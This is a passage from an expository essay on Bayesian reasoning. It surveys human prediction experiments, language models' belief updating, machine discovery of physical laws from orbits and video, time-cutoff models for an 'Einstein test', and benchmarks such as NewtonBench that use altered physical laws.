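For films, the prior on total earnings is proportional to 1 divided by the total raised to some power *γ*. After a film has earned *t*, the probability that its total will exceed *x* is (*t*/*x*)^*γ*. The best guess is the *x* at which this probability is one half, which is 2^(1/*γ*) times *t*. A *γ* of about 1.7 roughly matches the records and makes the multiple 1.5, so the best guess for a film that has earned $10 million is a total of $15 million. The same rule would be absurd for human lifespans, since it would predict that a 10-year-old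 girl will die at 15.

The students' median guesses followed the right rule for each quantity. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish the medians from the ideal predictions for life spans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in Congress. The medians were also close to the ideal for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve.

For pharaohs, the guesses had the right form but were too high. Other students, asked how long a typical reign lasted, said 30 years, almost twice the true figure. Based on the records, the best guess adds about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled. With a prior based on 30 years, it adds about 12.4, which fits the students' guesses well. So the students apparently reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about how long pharaohs ruled.

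These medians can't show how well any one student reasoned, because each combines many people's answers, as Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* (2008). Suppose each student, when asked about the 18-year-old, answers with the age at which one particular man died. If life spans average 75 years with a standard deviation of 16, half of the guesses will miss 75 by more than 11 years. But about 39 students answered each version of the question, and the median of that many guesses will typically be within about three years of 75. The group would look nearly ideal even though each member knew only one fact. Mozer and colleagues worked out a more careful version of this idea and found that two remembered examples per person were enough to explain the group's accuracy.

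A later experiment, *The wisdom of individuals*, distinguished between the two accounts by using each guess to set the number in the next question, over many rounds. If people know the whole distribution and reason in a Bayesian way, the guesses should gradually come to resemble that distribution, whatever number the chain started with. If people rely on a couple of examples, the guesses should form a different pattern. The results favored the Bayesian account, which suggests that individuals know more about the distribution than they could learn from two examples. Individual guesses may still be far from ideal, because a person can know the distribution well and answer erratically.

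Differences between the tasks may partly explain the contrast with the bags of chips. In the everyday tasks, people get only one observation, so they don't have to combine several, and they have spent years acquiring the prior. The experiment mainly tests whether they have learned how long things last and can apply that knowledge to one number.

### Language models and Bayes' theorem

Researchers now give similar tests to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. The clearest successes come from small networks trained on artificial problems. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who call their problems "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the correct probabilities are known exactly. In one, the network sees part of a secret code that pairs each symbol with a different one. If the code has 20 symbols and the network has seen 12 pairs,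 the eight unused symbols are equally likely to come next. Agarwal and colleagues reported that their networks matched the ideal probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit.

The results are less clear for large models trained on ordinary text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. This tests coherence rather than accuracy, since a model can update perfectly from wrong likelihoods.

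Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the quality of the evidence they gave to language models. The models gained confidence as they should when the evidence was true, but departed from Bayesian principles with other kinds of evidence. How badly they did depended on how irrelevant the evidence was. Strong evidence could also make them very confident without making them accurate.

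In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models decided whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of argument. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, and the small models' beliefs correlated less. All the models deviated from Bayesian updating, even when instructed to follow it. A high correlation would not have ruled out conservatism, or updating too little. If every case started at even odds, a juror whose log-odds always moved exactly a third as far as they should would have log-odds that correlated perfectly with the ideal ones.

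*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models' final probabilities with the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods, in scenarios that included one about a pilot who might be a man or a woman. In one of its studies, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from OpenAI's GPT-4o were infinite, which means that the model gave the evidence zero probability under the alternative hypothesis. By Bayes' theorem, any reasoner whose prior isn't zero should then be certain, but only 75.4% of GPT-4o's final probabilities were 95% or higher. If both percentages cover the same answers, at least 23.6% of the answers were below 95% when the model's own likelihoods implied 100%. The corresponding figures for Anthropic's Claude were 95.6% and 89.3%, so on the same assumption at least 6.3% of its answers were inconsistent in this way.

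A test is easy to pass when the model considers the evidence conclusive, because the prior no longer matters. The infinite likelihood ratio is probably the more serious error, since almost all real evidence is possible under the alternative. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, since larger models have tended to be more consistent.

### Hypotheses that the experimenter supplies

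In most of these experiments, the experimenter names the possible bags, objects or codes, and the subject only has to shift probability among them. Subjects making everyday predictions also have to bring a prior from outside the laboratory, but the experimenter still tells them which quantity to estimate.

A subject who considers other possibilities can even score worse for doing so. Suppose she suspects that the chips tell her nothing about the bag, perhaps because the experimenter is playing a trick, and that red and blue are equally likely on every draw. Eight reds and four blues are almost exactly as probable under this suspicion as under the experimenter's account, so the draws barely change how strongly she should hold it. If she gave it a probability of 46% at the start, her correct answer would be 75%, the same as the typical conservative answer. Few subjects can be that suspicious,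 so distrust is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. But the experiment can't distinguish a suspicious subject who updates perfectly from a trusting one who ignores two thirds of the evidence.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* argues that a language model's good updating on controlled tasks doesn't reveal where an understanding of causes comes from. The same is true of people. An efficiency of 5% or 50% measures how well someone chooses among four shapes, and a person could score 100% without thinking of a fifth. Einstein, by contrast, had to come up with his theory rather than choose it from a list.

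## Machines given orbits and video: from prediction to law

A program that searches for a physical law needs a source of candidate laws, as Einstein did. Its designers usually supply part of the answer when they choose what to measure, which symbols an equation may contain and how to score it. These choices narrow the search as evidence would: a true assumption that leaves only a thousandth of the prior probability is equivalent to about ten bits of data. A fair comparison with an ideal reasoner who sees three frames of a falling apple therefore has to count the program's assumptions as well as its data.

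### Laws from a tracked pendulum

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used cameras to track weights on springs, a pendulum and a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first. Their program used *symbolic regression*, which searches for both the form of an equation and the numbers in it. The program starts with random equations, keeps those that fit best, and mutates and recombines them.

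They were mainly looking for quantities that stay constant as a system moves, such as energy. A good fit isn't enough to identify these, because sin² *θ* + cos² *θ* is constant however the pendulum moves. They therefore required each equation to predict how one variable changes relative to another. For a pendulum with angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*, the program found that this quantity stays constant:

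*ω*² − 19.6 cos *θ*

If the angle changes slightly, the velocity must change by just enough to compensate, so

change in *ω* ÷ change in *θ* = −9.8 sin *θ* / *ω*

The program could check this ratio against the tracked motion. The trivial identity predicts no ratio at all.

The program needed little data. The paper's *Supporting Online Material* lists 556 measurements for the pendulum and 1,520 for the double pendulum, and estimates that the program's search space contained about 10^108 possible equations. If all were equally likely, 359 bits would be enough to single one out. Each double-pendulum measurement contains two angles and two velocities, which makes 6,080 numbers in total. If each number provided just one useful bit, the data would contain about 17 times the evidence required.

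The search was much harder, taking 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores for the double pendulum. When Schmidt and Lipson started the program with terms from the laws of simpler systems, the time fell to seven or eight hours. The data were the same, so the whole speedup came from the better starting point.

More data of the same kind would not always have helped. Given only fast, chaotic swings, the program settled on the conservation of angular momentum, which nearly holds when gravity matters little. Given only slow swings, it found approximations that use *θ* in place of sin *θ*. It found the exact energy law only when given both. For the single pendulum, it needed swings of roughly 40 degrees to find the full formula. The gap between *θ* and sin *θ* is 500 times larger at 40 degrees than at five, and the expected evidence grows with the square of the gap. One measurement at 40 degrees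 therefore provides as much expected evidence as about 250,000 equally precise measurements at five.

### "Without any prior knowledge"

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program worked "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". But they had converted the positions of the camera markers into angles, and they supplied addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine as building blocks. Without sine and cosine, the program produced *ω*² + 9.71*θ*² − 0.70*θ*⁴, which is only an approximation. Their choice of variables also influenced the kind of law it found. Positions alone led to the equation of a circle, velocities led to energy laws, and accelerations led to Newton's second law. The program produced a final list of about ten equations, and a person chose one of them.

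Hillar and Sommer (2012) made a more serious objection in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They proved that the published scoring rule gives every equation a perfect score when a system has more than two variables. They concluded that Schmidt and Lipson had probably used a different rule, and showed that the most likely candidate has consequences of classical mechanics built into it, including Newton's second law in some cases. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment.

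The objection is weaker for the single pendulum, where the rule requires only that some quantity stay constant during the swing. That is a real assumption, but the program still has to find out which quantity.

### Finding the variables in a video

A camera records pixels, from which variables such as angles must be inferred. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, notes that the vast majority of methods rely on someone already knowing which variables matter.

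Udrescu and Tegmark's *Symbolic Pregression* (2020) tackles this problem for distorted video. Its program compresses each frame into a few numbers and looks for a version of those numbers that makes the laws of motion as simple as possible. The preference for simplicity is essential, because the frames fit many sets of variables equally well. Suppose a weight on a spring obeys

acceleration of *x* = −*x*

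and a distorting lens makes the camera record *u* = *e*^*x* instead of *x*. The same motion then obeys

acceleration of *u* = (velocity of *u*)² / *u* − *u* ln *u*

Both descriptions predict the same pixels, so the video isn't evidence for one over the other. Solomonoff's prior would also favor the shorter one. But 2*x* obeys the same law as *x*, so even a preference for simple laws can't determine the unit of length.

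In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues describe a program that uses video of a system to estimate how many variables the system has and to propose candidates for them. They applied it to systems ranging from elastic double pendulums to flames. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later method that compresses the images, estimates how many dimensions the compressed images occupy, and rounds the estimate to a whole number.

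One can estimate this number by counting neighbors. If the recorded states lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many others. On a surface it takes in about four times as many, and in four dimensions about 16 times as many. A pendulum has two variables, an angle and a velocity, and a double pendulum has four. The number of variables also suggests why such methods need a lot of video. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 combinations for a pendulum but 10,000 for a double pendulum, and the program needs examples from a large share of them.

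Even when the number of variables is known, the law relating them still has to be found. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) searches for the variables and the equation together. It builds the equation from a library of candidate terms, such as polynomials and trigonometric functions, so the designers still decide which laws it can express.

### Twenty billion tokens of orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a program far more data and much less help. They trained a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The training data came to 20 billion *tokens*, the units such a network takes as input. The predictions were excellent. One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets don't move.

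Vafa and colleagues gave the network new tasks to test whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms describes a planet's state by its position, velocity and mass. Given a few values of an unknown quantity that depends on the state, she will guess similar values for planets in similar states. They made 100 small datasets of this kind, each with 100 examples, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. They then compared the network's guesses about other orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true states. The network often made similar guesses for planets in very different states, and different guesses for planets in nearly the same state.

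They then trained the network further on examples of gravitational force. Symbolic regression on the network's force predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends on only one of the two masses and not on the distance. The same procedure gave Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but this probably reads too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same trained network, which applies the same function to each. If that function has no simple formula, symbolic regression can easily return a different bad approximation for each sample. The result does show that the network's force predictions followed no simple law.

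The oracle shows how much the right variables help. The regression could use ten symbols: the two masses, the distance, a constant and six operations. Newton's law is eight symbols long, so it is one of at most 100 million formulas of that length, and 27 bits are enough to single it out. A force measured to one part in a million can supply about 20 bits. With the right variables, a few precise measurements could therefore be enough to identify the law.

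### Why good predictions didn't require Newton

Every planet in the training data moved in an ellipse, the path that Kepler described and Newton later explained. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, and Vafa and colleagues computed the paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's laws, with one constant for each star, therefore predict the data as well as Newton's do. An ideal updater would have to choose between them by description length, and it isn't obvious that Newton's would be shorter. Newton's laws predict better on other problems, such as planets that disturb each other's orbits, but the network never saw those.

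The orbits also contained almost no information about the planets' masses. Because all bodies fall at the same rate, a light planet follows practically the same path whatever its mass. Even an ideal reasoner could work out only the planet's acceleration from its path, not the force on it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the further training, so the network only had to work out how force depends on distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was again nothing like Newton's.

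Similarly, networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Their training did not require them to distinguish between positions that allow the same moves.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's path and ten force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in all three models' training text, so they had the right hypothesis available but failed to connect it with the numbers. Newer models may well do better.

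### Networks that do find a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring bins were no more alike than any other two tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

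The bins were also coarse, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The second difference of three positions, which revealed the apple's acceleration, is about one bin for the Earth at weekly intervals and 900 times smaller for Neptune. A network could hardly learn the force from three neighboring positions, although a long stretch of orbit would determine it.

Liu and colleagues built a simpler test in which the network received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the positions during training made the network much more stable. They then varied how many past positions it could use and checked how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from its internal activity.

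Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from a model given 100 past positions, but the force less well. From a model given only two, they could read the force better than the dimensions. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

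The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next are enough to calculate the acceleration, so a network that predicts well from two positions must more or less compute it. The designers also, in effect, gave the network the fact that two positions are enough, which the physicists in Yudkowsky's story needed a fourth grid to learn. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, their method finds a force only if the researcher already knows to look for one, and the network doesn't produce an equation.

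In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons, a period in which Neptune completes less than a fifth of an orbit. Symbolic regression on part of the trained network produced a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also estimated the masses of the bodies.

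Its network calculated an influence between each pair of bodies and added the influences together. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier paper on the approach, points out that these two steps correspond to forces and their addition in classical mechanics. According to Vafa and colleagues, the 2022 network also had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

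| Experiment | Data | What the designers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | 10 million simulated systems | positions in 7,000 bins | accurate orbits, no simple force law |
| Liu and colleagues, long memory | simulated orbits | numerical coordinates, noise in training | ellipses |
| Liu and colleagues, short memory | simulated orbits | the same, and a limit of two past positions | forces |
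| *Rediscovering orbital mechanics* | 30 years of one solar system | laws of motion, one force rule for all pairs | Newton's law of gravitation |

We can estimate how many bits the last assumption in the table saves. Ten bodies form 45 pairs. If each pair had its own 27-bit law, the laws would take 1,215 bits, while one shared law takes 27. Solomonoff's prior would therefore favor the shared law by nearly 1,200 bits, without a designer having to build that assumption in. An ordinary transformer's prior doesn't favor a single short law as strongly, so Vafa and colleagues' network fell short mainly because of its prior. More orbits of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

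Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) present *AI-Newton*, a "concept-driven" system for discovering physical laws, and have published a proof-of-concept version of the program. In their title, they describe it as working "without Prior Physical Knowledge", which is close to what Schmidt and Lipson claimed in 2009. Such a claim can be true in the sense that nobody gave the system a law of physics, but the choice of variables, building blocks and scoring rule can still help a system a lot.

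### Patterns, laws and principles

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of physics into three rough stages. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns. Kepler found mathematical laws that fitted the data but didn't explain it. Newton, Einstein and others found principles from which many laws follow. Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI has been moving in the opposite direction. Early programs searched for equations, while many of the best-known recent systems predict the weather or the shapes of proteins without producing any. The researchers think this is because people chose to build predictive systems, since accurate predictions are useful immediately.

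The orbit experiments fit this division quite well. Vafa and colleagues' network found patterns, Liu and colleagues' long-memory network found something like Kepler's ellipses, and the 2022 network led to Newton's formula. But people supplied the idea that any two bodies exert forces on each other and that these forces add up.

Shalyt and colleagues say that no AI system has yet made a discovery in physics by successfully using a new principle or inventing a new mathematical framework. Unlike an ideal updater, an AI system has to judge which ideas are worth the effort of working out. Shalyt and colleagues think this is harder than coming up with new ideas, which are easy to find in a large enough search space.

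They also report that building known laws into a network lets it learn from less data. This helps an engineer who already has the law, but new theories often have to start from sparse data that people have misunderstood. Some subjects may have no simple law, and Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether protein folding is one of them. If protein folding has no simple law, even Solomonoff's predictor could need a great deal of data to learn it.

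## The Einstein test and invented worlds: machines that cannot look up the answer

A modern language model can write out Einstein's field equations, but its training text probably contains them thousands of times. A model that could derive general relativity and a model that could only recall it would both give the right equations. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is about 1, so the correct answer provides roughly zero bits of evidence that the model could derive the theory.

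Simple changes to a test can make it harder for a model to recall the answer. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines prompts that tell a modern model to use only what was public before a chosen year and to assume it never learned the rest. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. In both cases the model has still been trained on the answer, and it is hard to tell how much that influenced its reply. Two more thorough remedies are to keep the answer out of the training text or to invent a world whose laws do not appear in any book.

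### Training on the library of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an "Einstein test" for AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that the test involves training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cut-off year affects how much the machine has to work out for itself. A library that ends in 1911 includes Einstein's 1907 review article, which contains the idea that gravity and acceleration are alike. The machine would still have to find the equations, but it would not have to think of the starting point. A cut-off in 1906 would test that step too. Zahavy thinks language models cannot make this step to new premises.

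The test would need more than a cut-off date to be fair. Ideally, independent experts would choose the discovery without telling the developers, assemble the literature from before it and check that nothing later had got in. If the machine requested the result of an experiment that physicists of the time could have done, the experts would supply it, doing the experiment themselves if nobody ever had. The machine would pass if its theory was mathematically equivalent to the historical one, or better.

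With assistants, the machine could arrange comparisons as Cavendish did, which someone who only watches apples fall cannot do. It could also ask for the eclipse photographs that Einstein couldn't get in 1914 because of the war, so in that respect its task would be easier than his.

### Models that stop in 1900, 1913 and 1930

Nobody seems to have run the full test yet, but several groups have trained models on old text. Michael Hla trained his model only on text from before 1900, which predates both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He considers the model too small for meaningful reasoning.

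Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that date because it is where the public domain ends in the United States. The cutoff comes 15 years after general relativity, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. They suggest testing it on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

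They have already tried something a little like this by showing talkie example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asking for new ones. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that talkie has some grasp of inverse functions, which seems fair. But a model at this level has no realistic chance of deriving the equations of curved space and time, whatever texts it was trained on.

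*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose 1913 cutoff suits the Einstein test much better. But training text that runs to the end of 1913 could still include the Entwurf theory, which used the right kind of mathematics even though its equations were wrong.

Old text is also poor training material, because the software that turns scanned pages into characters makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The software presumably makes more mistakes with equations than with prose. A mainly English collection like talkie's would also leave out much of what Einstein read and wrote, because it was in German.

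### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic wording, but some later knowledge got through. An early version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The full version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Modern text can get into the training data if a modern book has the wrong date in a catalog or an old book has a recent introduction. Newer AI systems that transcribe scanned pages are more accurate than older software, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Modern knowledge can also get in after the main training. To teach talkie to follow instructions, its makers used Anthropic's Claude, a modern model, to rate its answers.

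Asking the model is not a reliable way to check what it has learned. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that a second world war will happen, although its makers found that it has learned details of that war.

Researchers therefore also measure how improbable a model rates descriptions of later events, in bits per byte of text. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 historical events, and its average rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, gives a reason to doubt that such a rise proves a clean cut-off. Other models of older text showed a similar rise on the same test, including one whose training collection contained the work used for testing. A model may rate later events as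 less probable just because its training text contains less about them.

*A Language Model from 1913* adds a test of recall, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests leakage. This test is more direct, but even many such questions could miss the one leak that matters. A 1,000-token introduction to relativity would be one part in 260 million of a training corpus the size of talkie's. A model might learn nothing from one such passage, though it could learn a lot from fifty.

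The remaining risk of a leak limits how much evidence a pass could provide. If there is a 5% chance that a leak would let a machine pass without being able to infer the theory, a pass multiplies the odds that the machine has this ability by at most 20, which is 4.3 bits of evidence, however impressive its derivation looks. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would raise the limit to almost ten bits.

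### Hints in the question and hindsight in the marking

The testers know the answer, and their prompt can give part of it away even if no later text has leaked into the library. Suppose the physics of 1911 includes 1,000 puzzling or suggestive facts, and the prompt mentions three of them: that all bodies fall at the same rate, that Mercury's orbit differs slightly from Newton's prediction, and that nothing travels faster than light. There are about 166 million ways to choose three facts from 1,000, so this choice conveys about 27 bits about where to look. Those bits don't support any particular theory, but deciding which facts belonged together was much of Einstein's work.

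The same thing can happen after the machine answers. If it writes 10,000 theories and a physicist picks the one that resembles Einstein's, the physicist has supplied up to 13 bits. The machine itself would have to identify which of its theories is most likely to be true.

Hindsight can also make a marker too strict. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz responded when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887. Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it get shorter in the direction of travel, by just enough to hide the effect. If a machine with a library from 1904 gave Lorentz's answer, a modern physicist would probably mark it wrong, even though it accounts for the experiment. The physicist would be using evidence and a later consensus that the machine did not have.

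General relativity gives definite numbers for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, so testers would rely less on a vague resemblance between the machine's theory and Einstein's. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists give different weight to explaining a known result and predicting a new one. A machine given a 1911 library would already have the data on Mercury's orbit and could adjust its theory to fit. The bending of starlight would be a real prediction if nobody had given the machine the eclipse photographs, and testers could check it because they already know the answer.

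### Worlds with altered laws

An invented world avoids most problems with leaks, because nobody has written about its laws. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) turns 12 familiar laws of physics into 108 altered ones, for example by changing a square to a cube or an addition to a multiplication. In the simplest setting, the model chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the resulting force. In the other two settings, the law is part of a larger system, such as a simulated orbit, and the model is given some equations to help it work out the law. Testing each altered law in all three settings gives 324 tasks.

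The main score is the share of laws that the model recovers in the right form, regardless of the values of constants. Another language model marks the answers, and its marks match those of human experts 98.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the laws overall, but only 40.3% in the hardest combination of law and system.

A model can't look up the changed laws, but knowing the originals still helps. In the orbit experiments, Newton's law was one of about 100 million formulas of eight symbols, so finding it from scratch takes 27 bits of information. Only about 2,300 of those formulas differ from it in one or two symbols, and singling out one of them takes 11 bits. The easy laws in NewtonBench are one or two changes away from the original, so a model that knows Newton's law starts with an advantage of roughly 15 bits. The hard laws can be up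 to six changes away. About 19 million formulas are within that distance, which shrinks the advantage to between two and three bits. This is only a rough illustration, since real equations don't change one symbol at a time, but it suggests one reason why scores fall so steeply.

### Nine measurements or ninety-five

In the simplest setting a model needs very few measurements. Suppose the hidden law is

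force = *C* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*³

The model measures the force once, then again after doubling each input in turn. Doubling either mass doubles the force, and doubling the distance divides it by eight. If the law is a product of powers, these four measurements determine the three exponents and the constant. If the masses were added instead of multiplied, doubling one of two equal masses would multiply the force by 1.5, and a fifth measurement could distinguish the sum from a fractional power.

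Left to themselves, models take far more measurements. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to recover medium-difficulty laws. Without the ability to run code, it took an average of 95 measurements per law and recovered one law in six. With code, it took 43 and recovered 37.5% of the laws.

Mandve and Fernando then let a separate program choose the measurements. It begins by varying one input at a time, as in the example, and gives the model estimates of the exponents. The model proposes up to five equations, the program takes a few more measurements, and a fresh copy of the model writes the final law. With code, this procedure needed only 8.9 measurements on average and recovered 43.1% of the laws. They warn that the comparison is uneven because the program could take at most four measurements at a time after the first set, and only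 models using the program received the automatic estimates.

Versions of the program that chose measurements at random recovered about as many laws as versions that chose the measurements for which the proposed equations' predictions differed most. This is probably because the measurements had no noise. A result correct to six digits rules out almost any wrong equation wherever it is taken, so choosing carefully adds little. When the models failed, it was usually because they hadn't proposed the right equation, rather than because they lacked the evidence to confirm it.

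The effect of noise supports this reading. Zheng and colleagues added random errors to the measurements they gave GPT-5-mini, and even the smallest level, 0.0001, reduced its accuracy by 12% to 16%. If that level means a hundredth of a percent of each measurement, it would hardly affect an ideal updater. Even with errors of 10%, two forces measured at distances that differ by a factor of ten would provide about 190 bits for separating an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law. Separating an exponent of 2 from one of 2.1 is harder, and the same two measurements provide less than two bits with errors of 10%, but almost two million with errors of a hundredth of a percent. Such small errors leave nearly all the useful evidence in place, and the model failed to use it, perhaps because it had relied on recognizing exact ratios.

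Stronger models also did slightly worse when they could run code. Zheng and colleagues think these models settled too early on an equation that fitted fairly well and used the code to refine it.

### Keeping track of what the evidence says

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, studied how such attempts fail. They examined 243 attempts at NewtonBench by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. In 25.1% of them, the model made claims that its own data didn't support. In 16.9% it explored too narrow a range of ideas. In 15.7% it kept its hypothesis even after recognizing that a result conflicted with it, which looks like an extreme form of the conservatism that psychologists found in experiments with poker chips.

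The proposed remedy, EpiCompass, makes a model do some of an ideal updater's record-keeping. It keeps a list of hypotheses, each with a probability and a record of which experiments support it or conflict with it. After every new result, it checks all the hypotheses against all the data again. To add a hypothesis, the model must write four and choose one, and it must review the whole record before submitting an answer. The model estimates the probabilities itself, though, rather than calculating them with Bayes' theorem.

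| Model | Method | All NewtonBench tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Zheng and colleagues) | simple loop | 75.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Yu and colleagues) | simple loop | 46.6% | 3.7% |
| | EpiCompass | 60.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Yu and colleagues) | simple loop | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| | EpiCompass | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Yu and colleagues) | simple loop | 66.5% | 12.5% |
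| | EpiCompass | 72.1% | 16.7% |

The figures from Yu and colleagues date from November 2026, but they are for small, cheap models, and the best models of that time would probably do much better. For Flash-Lite, EpiCompass reduced the share of attempts in which the model kept a refuted hypothesis from 15.7% to 9.5%, but narrow exploration fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Better records apparently help a model apply evidence to the hypotheses it already has, but help much less with finding new ones.

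*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests models on published scientific laws and on altered versions of them. It finds that models don't consistently choose the best of the candidate laws they propose, so a model can propose the right law and still not choose it.

### When nobody lists the variables

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that NewtonBench specifies for the model which quantities matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes recent tests of this kind for leaving out the conceptual part of discovery and offers simulated worlds with stranger forces. The model places test particles in a world, observes their noisy paths, and submits a law and an explanation in words.

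A model's predictions can improve while its explanations get slightly worse. When Yu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash their bookkeeping system, its error in predicting the particles' paths fell to a tenth of what it had been, but its explanation score dropped from 0.539 to 0.506. Even with the system, it passed on the first attempt only 15.2% of the time.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms where a model can push objects around. Fourteen of the rooms each have one altered law of physics. Another has ordinary physics, three balls and a gray tile that does nothing. That room is a useful control because a model that expects something odd may wrongly conclude that it has found it.

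ARIA, a British public research funder, built five invented worlds with hidden laws of chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes a system called Albert, which divides the work among copies of a language model. One copy makes the first observations, another proposes theories, and others run the experiments or condense the records. In June 2026, ARIA reported that the best models had improved sharply over the previous six months, though more in some worlds than others. In a separate task, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients while paying for each trial. More elaborate software around the model brought almost no automatic benefit there. This fits poorly with the gains from EpiCompass, so the details of the software probably matter more than the amount.

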